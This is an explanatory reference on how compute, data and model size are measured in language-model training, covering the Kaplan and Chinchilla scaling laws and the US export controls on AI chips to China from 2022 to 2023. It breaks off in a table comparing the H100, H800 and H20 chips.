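# Computing power, data and model size in language models, and how US chip export controls shape Chinese AI

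## How compute, data and model size are measured

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek run on one. Three quantities describe how a company, or "lab", makes such a model: how many adjustable numbers the model contains, how much text it trains on, and how much arithmetic the training takes. Since 2020 researchers have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that describe how predictions improve as these quantities grow. The arithmetic runs on specialised chips, many designed by the American company Nvidia. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, which has left Chinese labs short of computing power.

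### Predicting the next token

Before training starts, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and contained about 16 billion words. These became about 23 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

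The model is a long chain of multiplications and additions. Its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by, and the model's size is how many parameters it has. They start out random, and training adjusts them. The models in the 2020 paper had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the parameters that turn tokens into numbers and mark their positions.

In each training step, the model receives a stretch of text (1,024 tokens in most of Kaplan and colleagues' runs) and, at every position, gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The text contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. The training program compares the prediction with the answer, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would have made the prediction better or worse, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Then it takes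 the next batch of text.

Models are compared here by their loss, and lower is better. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the reported figure is usually the average over many tokens. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. A model that gave equal probability to all 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8. At a loss of 3, the right token typically gets a probability of about 5 per cent, and at a loss of 2, about 14 per cent. The loss cannot fall to zero because most sentences could reasonably continue in more than one way.

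Researchers measure the loss on text that they kept out of training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for this. The loss also depends on the vocabulary, so it is hard to compare between models from different labs. It measures only how well a model predicts text, so researchers need separate tests to find out whether the model can fix a bug or prove a theorem.

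Training can go over the same text more than once, and each pass takes as much arithmetic as the first, so estimates of training compute count every token processed, including repeats. Kaplan and colleagues' standard schedule, for example, had 250,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each. The total was 131 billion tokens, or nearly six passes over their training text.

### Six operations per parameter per token

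Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used on a model or, loosely, the capacity of the chips that perform them. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. Kaplan and colleagues also used the petaflop/s-day, the number of operations a machine performs in a day at 10^15 operations per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

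A rule of thumb gives the training compute C of a model with N parameters that processes D tokens:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 comes from counting the operations for one parameter and one token, as Farhadi and Pratt (2026) do in a University of Washington lecture. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, it multiplies the parameter by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations. In the backward pass, the training program calculates how the loss would change if the parameter changed, which determines the direction in which to adjust the parameter. It also calculates how the loss would change if the incoming number changed, because the layer before produced that number and has parameters of its own to adjust. Each calculation takes one multiplication and one addition, so the backward pass takes 4 operations and the total is 6. How To Scale Your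 Model, an online textbook written at Google DeepMind, derives the same 2 and 4 for whole matrices in *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*.

Running a trained model to answer a user is called inference. It takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, a third as many as training, because it has no backward pass.

The rule's main omission is part of the work of attention, the mechanism by which the model relates each token to earlier ones. The part left out grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. How To Scale Your Model says that, in a large model with an internal width of about 8,000, it exceeds all the other work at about 64,000 tokens. Below a few thousand tokens, it hardly matters. The rule also needs a correction for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters, so N should count only the parameters each token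 uses.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

Dividing this compute by the hardware's speed gives the training time. EleutherAI, an open research group, defines compute as the number of chips, times the speed each chip actually reaches, times the seconds of training. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the job takes 1.47 billion chip-seconds, or about 408,000 chip-hours. A thousand chips would finish it in 17 days.

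Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that goes to useful work. Nvidia's H800, a chip it made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in the number format common in training, and the example assumes a utilisation of 40 per cent of such a peak. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, assume 15 to 35 per cent for the main training of Chinese models on H800s. Within that range, the same job would take between about 470,000 and 1.1 million chip-hours. A lab that raises its utilisation from 15 to 35 per cent gets more than twice as much useful computation per hour from the same chips.

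Denain and Wu put the rent of such a chip at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, so the 408,000 chip-hours would cost only about $0.6 million to $1.2 million. The job is also small by present standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip on which the H800 is based. A fleet of that size would supply 408,000 chip-hours in about a quarter of an hour.

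### Arithmetic speed, memory and interconnect

A chip's usefulness depends on more than its peak FLOP/s. *All About Rooflines*, from How To Scale Your Model, lists three limits on any computation: how fast the hardware does arithmetic, how fast it can move data, and how much data it can hold. On an AI chip, the last two depend largely on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in stacks beside the processor. Large jobs run on many chips at once, so they also need an interconnect, the links that carry data between chips.

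Whether arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth limits a chip depends on how many operations it performs for each byte it fetches from memory. This ratio is high in training because a batch holds hundreds of thousands of tokens or more, and the chip can use each parameter it fetches for many of them before fetching the next. Training speed is therefore limited by arithmetic speed.

The interconnect matters because the chips must exchange data throughout training. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The chips then add up their adjustments to the parameters to keep the copies identical. For 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, the adjustments come to 140 gigabytes per copy at every step. Larger models do not fit on one chip, so labs split them across several, which must then also pass intermediate results to each other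 within each step. If the links are slow, the processors sit idle. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links, which is one reason Denain and Wu assume a low utilisation for it.

Inference differs because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each new token the chip has to fetch all the parameters in use from memory again. For the same 70-billion-parameter model, on hardware that can hold its 140 gigabytes and read 3.5 trillion bytes per second, fetching the parameters takes 40 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, 2 × 70 billion operations, takes about 0.35 milliseconds at the speed assumed above. The processor is therefore idle more than 99 per cent of the time, and one twice as fast would barely shorten the wait for the answer.

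Labs get around part of this by serving many users together, so that one fetch of the parameters yields a token for each of them. On these figures, it would take about 115 simultaneous users to keep the arithmetic units busy. But the chip also has to read a separate key-value cache for each user, which stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, as *What is your GPU waiting for?*, from the research institute imec, describes. In an example from *How To Scale Your Model*, a mid-sized model needs 8 gigabytes of cache for one conversation of about 8,000 tokens. Sixteen such conversations would take up about as much memory as the 70-billion-parameter model itself. Designers use various methods to shrink the cache, but memory remains the bottleneck. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a hardware review, concludes that memory limits the running of these models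 more than arithmetic does. It adds that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, make the imbalance worse because they generate many more tokens per question.

Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed and interconnect, and inference on memory, but the division is rough. Processing a user's prompt, unlike writing the answer, handles many tokens at once and so stresses arithmetic much as training does. Serving a very large model takes several chips with fast links between them, and *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists this need alongside memory. Training also needs plenty of memory for the intermediate results used in the backward pass, although a lab can discard some of these and recompute them using extra FLOP. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model generates many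 attempts at a task and is rewarded for the good ones. Much of that work is inference, so Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for ordinary training.

### Experiments, the final run and users

A lab uses its chips to run experiments, to carry out the final training run that produces a model for release, and to serve users. The 6ND rule, applied to a released model, measures only the compute used in the final run.

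The final training run accounts for the smaller part of what a lab spends on compute for research and development. Before committing to a large run, a lab tests ideas at smaller scale, generates training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on compute for research and development with the estimated cost of their final runs. The final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese labs, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025. The MiniMax figure is uncertain because about 40 per cent of its training total comes from a rough estimate for one video model. These percentages are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of the operations performed.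 Even so, the published cost of training a model is a poor guide to the full cost of developing it.

How much goes to users varies more. Epoch AI has compiled figures for three companies, drawing on stock-market filings for the Chinese two and on press reports for Anthropic, the American developer of Claude:

| Company and period | Compute for research and development | Compute for serving users | Share for serving |
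|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share the year before, according to Epoch AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. The share for customers was low at Z.ai, probably because it had few paying users; its revenue in those six months was only $27 million.

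Chips are the input to a model that a foreign government can most easily withhold, because they are physical goods from a handful of suppliers, whereas text and ideas travel freely. A lab that cannot get enough chips can train a smaller model, use fewer tokens, let a run take longer, or look for techniques that get more out of each operation. It can also run fewer experiments or turn users away. The choice will depend on which property of the chip the law restricts, since a shortage of memory causes different problems from a shortage of arithmetic speed. This reference covers what Chinese labs have done since 2022 and the harder question of whether scarcity has permanently pushed them into particular kinds of AI work or left them doing the same work as their American rivals with less computing power.

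## 2020 to 2022: the scaling laws

How much a lab loses by having fewer chips depends on how quickly a model's predictions get worse as its training compute shrinks. Researchers at OpenAI measured this in 2020, and a team at Google's DeepMind corrected part of their answer in 2022. Others have since refined the two teams' formulas, which are still the usual starting point for estimating how good a model a lab can train with a given amount of compute.

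The idea behind the scaling laws predates them. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power had repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem, for example in chess and speech recognition. He gave no formula, but the scaling laws supplied one for a single task, predicting text.

### Power laws

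Kaplan and colleagues varied both the size of their models and the amount of text, from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for how the loss L depends on parameters, tokens or compute when the other quantities are not holding the model back. With compute C in petaflop/s-days, the formulas are:

- parameters: L = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076
- tokens: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095
- compute: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

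These are power laws, so each doubling lowers the loss by a fixed percentage: about 5 per cent for parameters, 6 per cent for tokens and 3 per cent for compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only 11 per cent, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much. But the trend was very regular, and the compute formula held over eight orders of magnitude. The large constants depend on the vocabulary and have no deeper meaning.

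The shape of the model had little effect on its loss. With the number of parameters held fixed, a model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. This gives Sutton's view only limited support, because these models were all transformers, the design that most language models now use. Kaplan and colleagues also tried LSTMs, an older design, which predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but did worse on later ones.

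Kaplan and colleagues then worked out how a lab should divide a fixed compute budget, C. They found that the number of parameters should grow as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as C^0.27, so a lab with ten times the compute would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Parameters get the larger share even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, doubling the tokens lowers the loss more than doubling the parameters does. This is because larger models learn more from each token and so reach a given loss in fewer steps. Kaplan and colleagues therefore advised labs to train very large models and stop early, at about 10 per cent above the loss the model would eventually reach. They estimated that this takes 65 per cent less compute than reaching the same loss with a smaller model trained almost to its limit.

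"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" also noted that its laws could not all hold indefinitely. If the amount of training text grew as slowly as the paper recommended, the compute formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the token formula allowed. The paper estimated that this would happen at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten, and considered that point still many orders of magnitude away. Within two years, DeepMind had used about 6,700 petaflop/s-days to train its Gopher model.

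### Parameters and tokens in equal proportion

By then the largest models had grown much faster than their training text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, gave the sizes of several of them, along with their own model, Chinchilla:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
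| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best split in three ways. In one, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the run with the lowest loss at each level of compute. In another, they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and trained a range of model sizes on each. On a fixed budget, a model that is too small lacks capacity and a model that is too large sees too little text, so a plot of loss against size has a valley, and the best size lies at the bottom of it. They also fitted a single formula to all the final losses:

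L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The second term is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra loss from training on only D tokens.

By the 6ND rule, a fixed compute budget C fixes the product of N and D, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. The loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in parameters would lower it by as much as the matching decrease in tokens would raise it, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The best N therefore grows as C to the power β/(α+β). If α and β were equal, that power would be one half, and parameters and tokens would grow at the same rate.

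All three methods gave an exponent for parameters close to one half (0.50 from the comparison of runs, 0.49 from the valleys and 0.46 from the formula), whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. A lab with ten times the compute should therefore make its model about 3.2 times as large and train it on about 3.2 times as much text. In practice, this meant training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

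Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, used about as much training compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times as many tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, it averaged 65.1 per cent, compared with Gopher's 54.4 per cent. Because it was smaller, it also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run.

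The comparison was imperfect. Chinchilla was trained with a better method of adjusting the parameters, which lowers the loss on its own, and its larger training text was more likely to include some test material. There were also only two large runs to compare. But Hoffmann and colleagues also compared two smaller models at 10^21 FLOP, using the same batch size and learning rate for both. Again the size they recommended did better, with a 2.8-billion-parameter model beating the 4.7-billion-parameter model sized according to Kaplan and colleagues' law.

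### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Labs usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan and colleagues had lowered it on the same long schedule in every run. A model measured partway through a run had not yet benefited from a lower learning rate, so short training looked worse than it was.

This turned out to explain little of the gap. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the 2020 result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters and then changed the set-up step by step. On one of their two datasets, the exponent for parameters moved as follows:

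| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Counting the arithmetic in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no gradual lowering | 0.50 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' raw exponent was 0.88, which they then adjusted to allow for their batch size.

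When Kaplan and colleagues counted compute, they left out the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In Porian and colleagues' models, this omission understates the arithmetic by about 10 per cent for the largest and about 90 per cent for the smallest, so it distorts the trend across model sizes.

The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. In the 2020 experiments it lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. Small models would ideally have finished training before the warm-up ended, but they had to continue until it was over. Training with a small compute budget therefore seemed to require a lot of text, and the amount required seemed to grow slowly as the budget rose. The batch size caused a similar problem because it was so large that a small model, trained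 with the compute budget best suited to its size, got only a few hundred steps.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, used a Chinchilla-style formula to simulate 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had used. They counted parameters as Kaplan and colleagues had in 2020 and got an exponent close to 0.73. The same underlying law can therefore produce either Kaplan's exponent or Chinchilla's, depending on how small the models are and which parameters researchers count.

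Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that a scaling law holds for models with as few as 4 million parameters, but only if researchers tune the training settings very thoroughly. They saw no law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, and needed 256 to get an accurate one. They also found that how parameters are counted makes little difference, which is hard to reconcile with the importance the 2024 papers gave it.

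Chinchilla's fitted formula had a problem of its own. It implied that the best ratio at Chinchilla's compute was about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, pointed to about 20. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the colours in one of the original charts and fitted the formula again:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

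This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The original had two errors. The fitting program stopped before it reached the best values, as Hoffmann's team confirmed, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published version worse. The early stop also explained why the margin of error was suspiciously narrow. Justifying a margin that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

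The correction did not change the practical advice, and neither has later work. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that parameter counts in the 2022 paper differed by up to 15 per cent from those given by the standard formula. They repeated the analysis with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The form of the equation is less settled. *Skaling* (2026) proposes one that combines Chinchilla's exponents with the 2020 formula's way of linking parameters and tokens, and in most of its tests this equation predicts the loss of unseen runs more accurately.

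### A tenfold cut in compute

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough price for a shortage of chips. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the published values give:

L = 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Suppose a lab has a tenth of that compute and divides the cut equally. It would train about 22 billion parameters on about 440 billion tokens:

L = 1.69 + 0.124 + 0.225 ≈ 2.04

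The corrected values give 1.97 and 2.05, a slightly smaller gap. Either way, cutting compute by 90 per cent raises the loss by only about 5 per cent.

That understates the damage. No amount of compute can remove the 1.69, so it makes more sense to compare the loss above it, which rises from 0.25 to 0.35, or by about 40 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues had already suggested that the distance from the minimum possible loss might be a more meaningful measure, and that a small change in it could change quality a lot. Small differences in the loss per token also compound over a passage. An increase of 0.1 lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a tenth, from 14.4 to 13.0 per cent, which makes a 100-token passage about 20,000 times less probable under the model.

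The published formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, about 0.06 higher than Chinchilla's, and Gopher scored 7.6 percentage points lower on MMLU. Other differences between the models may explain some of that gap, but it suggests that a difference of a few hundredths in loss can matter for test scores.

The same comparison shows how much less compute a lab needs if it balances parameters and tokens well. Halving both for Chinchilla cuts the compute to a quarter and gives a predicted loss of 1.99, the same as Gopher's. With the corrected values, the reduction is only a little over twofold. In 2022, a lab with half of a rival's chips could have matched the rival by choosing a better model size, but it could make that gain only once, and the rival could make it too after reading the same paper.

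A model can also be somewhat larger or smaller than the best size without needing much more training compute. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needed at most 20 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. This gives labs room to consider inference, which "compute-optimal" leaves out because it refers only to training. A lab that expects many users can reduce the compute it needs for inference by training a smaller model for longer, a practice Porian and colleagues described as increasingly common by 2024. The choice is harder for a lab short of chips, because the extra training and the later inference draw on the same supply.

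### When text runs short

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that, with text growing in step with parameters, a compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens, some 70 times as many as Gopher was trained on. They assumed that nearly all the text would be new to the model, but labs cannot always find that much new text.

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of training on repeated text instead of new text. They trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, for as many as 1,500 passes over the same text. A few repeats did almost no harm. One model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its loss was only 0.5 per cent higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

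They built this into the Chinchilla formula by replacing the token count D with an effective count:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* measures how quickly repeats lose their value, and it was about 15 in the experiments. With that value, four passes over the same text are worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much new text, and 16 passes are worth about 10.5 times as much. No number of repeats can be worth more than 16 times the original text. As the total approaches that limit, each further pass uses as much compute as the first but adds almost nothing.

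Extra parameters lose value faster than repeated passes over the same text, so a lab with limited text should use additional compute for more passes before using it for a bigger model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. A model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla law recommended, trained for more passes, reached a lower loss than one of the recommended size.

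They also looked for other sources of text. Mixing in computer code could double the effective supply of tokens, even when the test was in ordinary language. Filtering out poor text helped mainly when the original collection was noisy. Labs also train on synthetic data, meaning text that a model has written. The repetition law has no term for synthetic data, and it is not obvious how to count it, because it can contain new sentences without much new information.

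Researchers disagree about how text quality affects the best split. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, reported in 2024 that better text favours larger models and fewer tokens per parameter. It based this partly on a higher exponent, 0.578, for a collection of web pages it considered especially good. Porian and colleagues trained on the same collection and got 0.52. Because the collection is small, they suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text, but they did not show this.

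*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applies the repetition law to diffusion models, which do not write strictly from left to right, and reports that they do better than ordinary language models when text is scarce. They may not suit a lab that is mainly short of chips. Under the Chinchilla law, a lab with a tenth of the compute needs only about a third of the text, so it should run short of text later than rivals with more compute.

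### Loss and abilities

Both laws predict only the loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth progress in loss might hide abrupt changes in ability. Researchers later documented such jumps, known as emergent capabilities. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) explains that these jumps are hard to predict because models too small to have the ability all perform about equally badly.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes other tasks on which performance gets worse with scale, changes direction or shows no trend. Realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental set-up can also alter the relation between loss and performance. Lourie and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks scale reliably. Under controlled conditions, however, accuracy often follows a simple power law in compute, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the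 Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). The pattern tends to break when labs use different data and training methods. A lab with few chips can therefore use the formula to predict a loss of 2.04, but not to predict which tasks its model will manage.

Even loss has limits as a way to compare models. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that two models trained on the same text have the same abilities if they have the same loss, despite differences in size and design. Chinese and American labs train on different and mostly unpublished collections of text, so their losses would be a poor guide to which model was more capable, even if both sides released them.

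The scaling laws also assume fixed methods, since each set of constants describes models of one design, trained in one way. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find methods that would raise the exponents. Better methods lower the loss that a model reaches with a given amount of compute, so a lab with a tenth of its rivals' compute need not end up at the loss that the 2022 formula predicts. How far it can close the gap depends on how fast its methods improve compared with its rivals', which the formulas do not account for.

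## 2022 to 2024: the first US controls on AI chips

The US government could restrict the chips Chinese researchers used, though it could not stop them from improving their methods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, imposed these restrictions in three main rounds between October 2022 and December 2024. The first covered chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. A year later, BIS dropped the test for links and tightened the limits on speed. In 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and more of the tools that Chinese factories need to make advanced chips.

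### Why officials chose chips

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser explained the new policy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but would now seek "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. He attributed new scientific discoveries and military modernisation to advances in computing hardware, algorithms and large datasets.

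Hardware is easier to withhold than data or research. A government can count shipments of chips and ask who the buyer is. There were also few companies to watch, because Nvidia designed most of the chips in AI data centres and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described its targets as "key gateway items", meaning goods that Chinese organisations needed but that nobody in China made. US export law does not cover published information or the results of fundamental research, as BIS (2023) confirmed when it revised the controls. Chinese labs could therefore go on reading papers such as Hoffmann and colleagues' on compute-optimal training, and much of the text they needed was on the open web.

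The US government gave military and humanitarian reasons for the controls. According to the text of the first rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2022), China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), a briefing for exporters, added that AI could speed up military decisions and help run disinformation campaigns. By 2023, BIS was also citing large AI models themselves as a concern. In a later speech, Jake Sullivan said that advanced AI systems require large volumes of advanced chips (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Boston Global Forum, 2024).

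BIS also applied the controls to ordinary Chinese companies, citing China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. If a chip sold to a civilian company may end up serving the military, checking the buyer offers little protection, so BIS restricted sales of the chips to the whole country.

### How a control works

BIS keeps a list of goods, each defined by technical measurements. In 2022 it added an entry for AI chips, numbered 3A090, and another for computers that contain them, so that sellers could not avoid the control by shipping a chip inside a server. The chips are defined only by their performance. When an exporter asked what BIS meant by artificial intelligence, Kendler replied that the controls did not rely on a definition of it.

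A company needs a licence to sell a listed chip to China, and its customer needs one to pass the chip to another user there. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews most of these applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it expects to refuse unless the applicant gives it a reason not to. It judges some applications case by case, such as those to supply chipmaking equipment to factories in China that belong to American or allied companies. BIS expected the new chip controls to add about 1,600 applications a year.

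The controls also have to reach goods made outside the United States, since Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS does this through foreign direct product rules, which extend US law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology, software or tools. The 2022 rule applies to a foreign-made chip if it exceeds the performance limits, its production depended on certain American technology or equipment, and the seller knows, or has reason to know, that it is going to China. The rule also covers Chinese designs, so a Chinese company cannot simply design a fast chip and order it from a Taiwanese factory.

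BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that can receive a wider range of goods only under licence. The 2022 rule extended US controls to more foreign-made goods bound for 28 Chinese organisations already on the list. They included seven national supercomputing centres and several AI companies, among them SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

### October 2022: speed and links together

The first rule covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes per second, counting both directions, and its speed score had to reach 4,800. BIS calculated the score by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performed 300 trillion 16-bit operations or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second would score 4,800.

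These limits were at or just below the specifications of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its links carry 600 gigabytes per second. The newer H100 was well over both limits. Some weeks before the rule, Nvidia and its rival AMD had disclosed that the government had told them to get licences for their best AI chips.

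Nvidia then made two chips for China, the A800 and the H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes their silicon as basically identical to that of the restricted A100 and H100. Nvidia slowed the links between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. It also cut the H800's speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly at all for language models. The H800's speed score was still more than three times the limit, but Nvidia could sell it without a licence because its links were slow enough.

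The same rule restricted supplies to supercomputers and the most advanced chip factories in China. For processors, it covered factories that could make three-dimensional transistors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better. BIS also required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before helping such factories, even if no American goods were involved.

### October 2023: total processing performance and density

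BIS concluded that some chips below the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. In October 2023, it removed the test for links from the definition and gave the speed score a more precise form, called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Chips can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so BIS uses whichever format gives the highest score. It ignores the extra speed that manufacturers advertise for data with many zeros.

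A limit on TPP alone would have left another way round, which was to buy a larger number of smaller chips. BIS therefore added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Suppose a chip of 811 square millimetres, about the area of an H100, has a TPP of 4,800. Its density is 5.92. If the manufacturer split it into three chips, each would have a TPP of 1,600 and an area of about 270 square millimetres, and the density would still be 5.92. The new limits cover all of these chips:

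- BIS presumes denial for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- In a lower tier, a seller can notify BIS and ship the chip unless the government objects within 25 days. This tier covers a TPP of 2,400 to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, and a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92.

Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800, which spares most gaming hardware.

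The H800 fell under the ban because there was no longer a link test to exempt it. It has a TPP of about 15,800 and a density of about 19. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has an area of about 814 square millimetres but is much slower at arithmetic. Its TPP is 2,368, 1.3 per cent below the 2,400 at which the lower tier would have applied. Its density is 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have put it in that tier at its speed. Nvidia could therefore sell it to China without even notifying BIS.

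The 2023 rule also covered more countries, because chips were reaching China through third parties. Exporters now needed licences to sell to many other countries, although BIS would normally approve these sales unless the buyer had its headquarters or parent company in China or another country of concern. BIS had also found that Chinese companies were remotely using restricted chips in data centres abroad. It asked cloud companies for comments on how it might regulate this, and the question remained open into 2025.

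### What the H800 and H20 could do

The table gives Nvidia's peak figures for the server versions of the three chips. Computing speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, and interconnect speeds combine both directions.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (trillion FLOP/s) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Interconnect (gigabytes per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
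| TPP | about 15,800 | about 15,800 | 2,368 |

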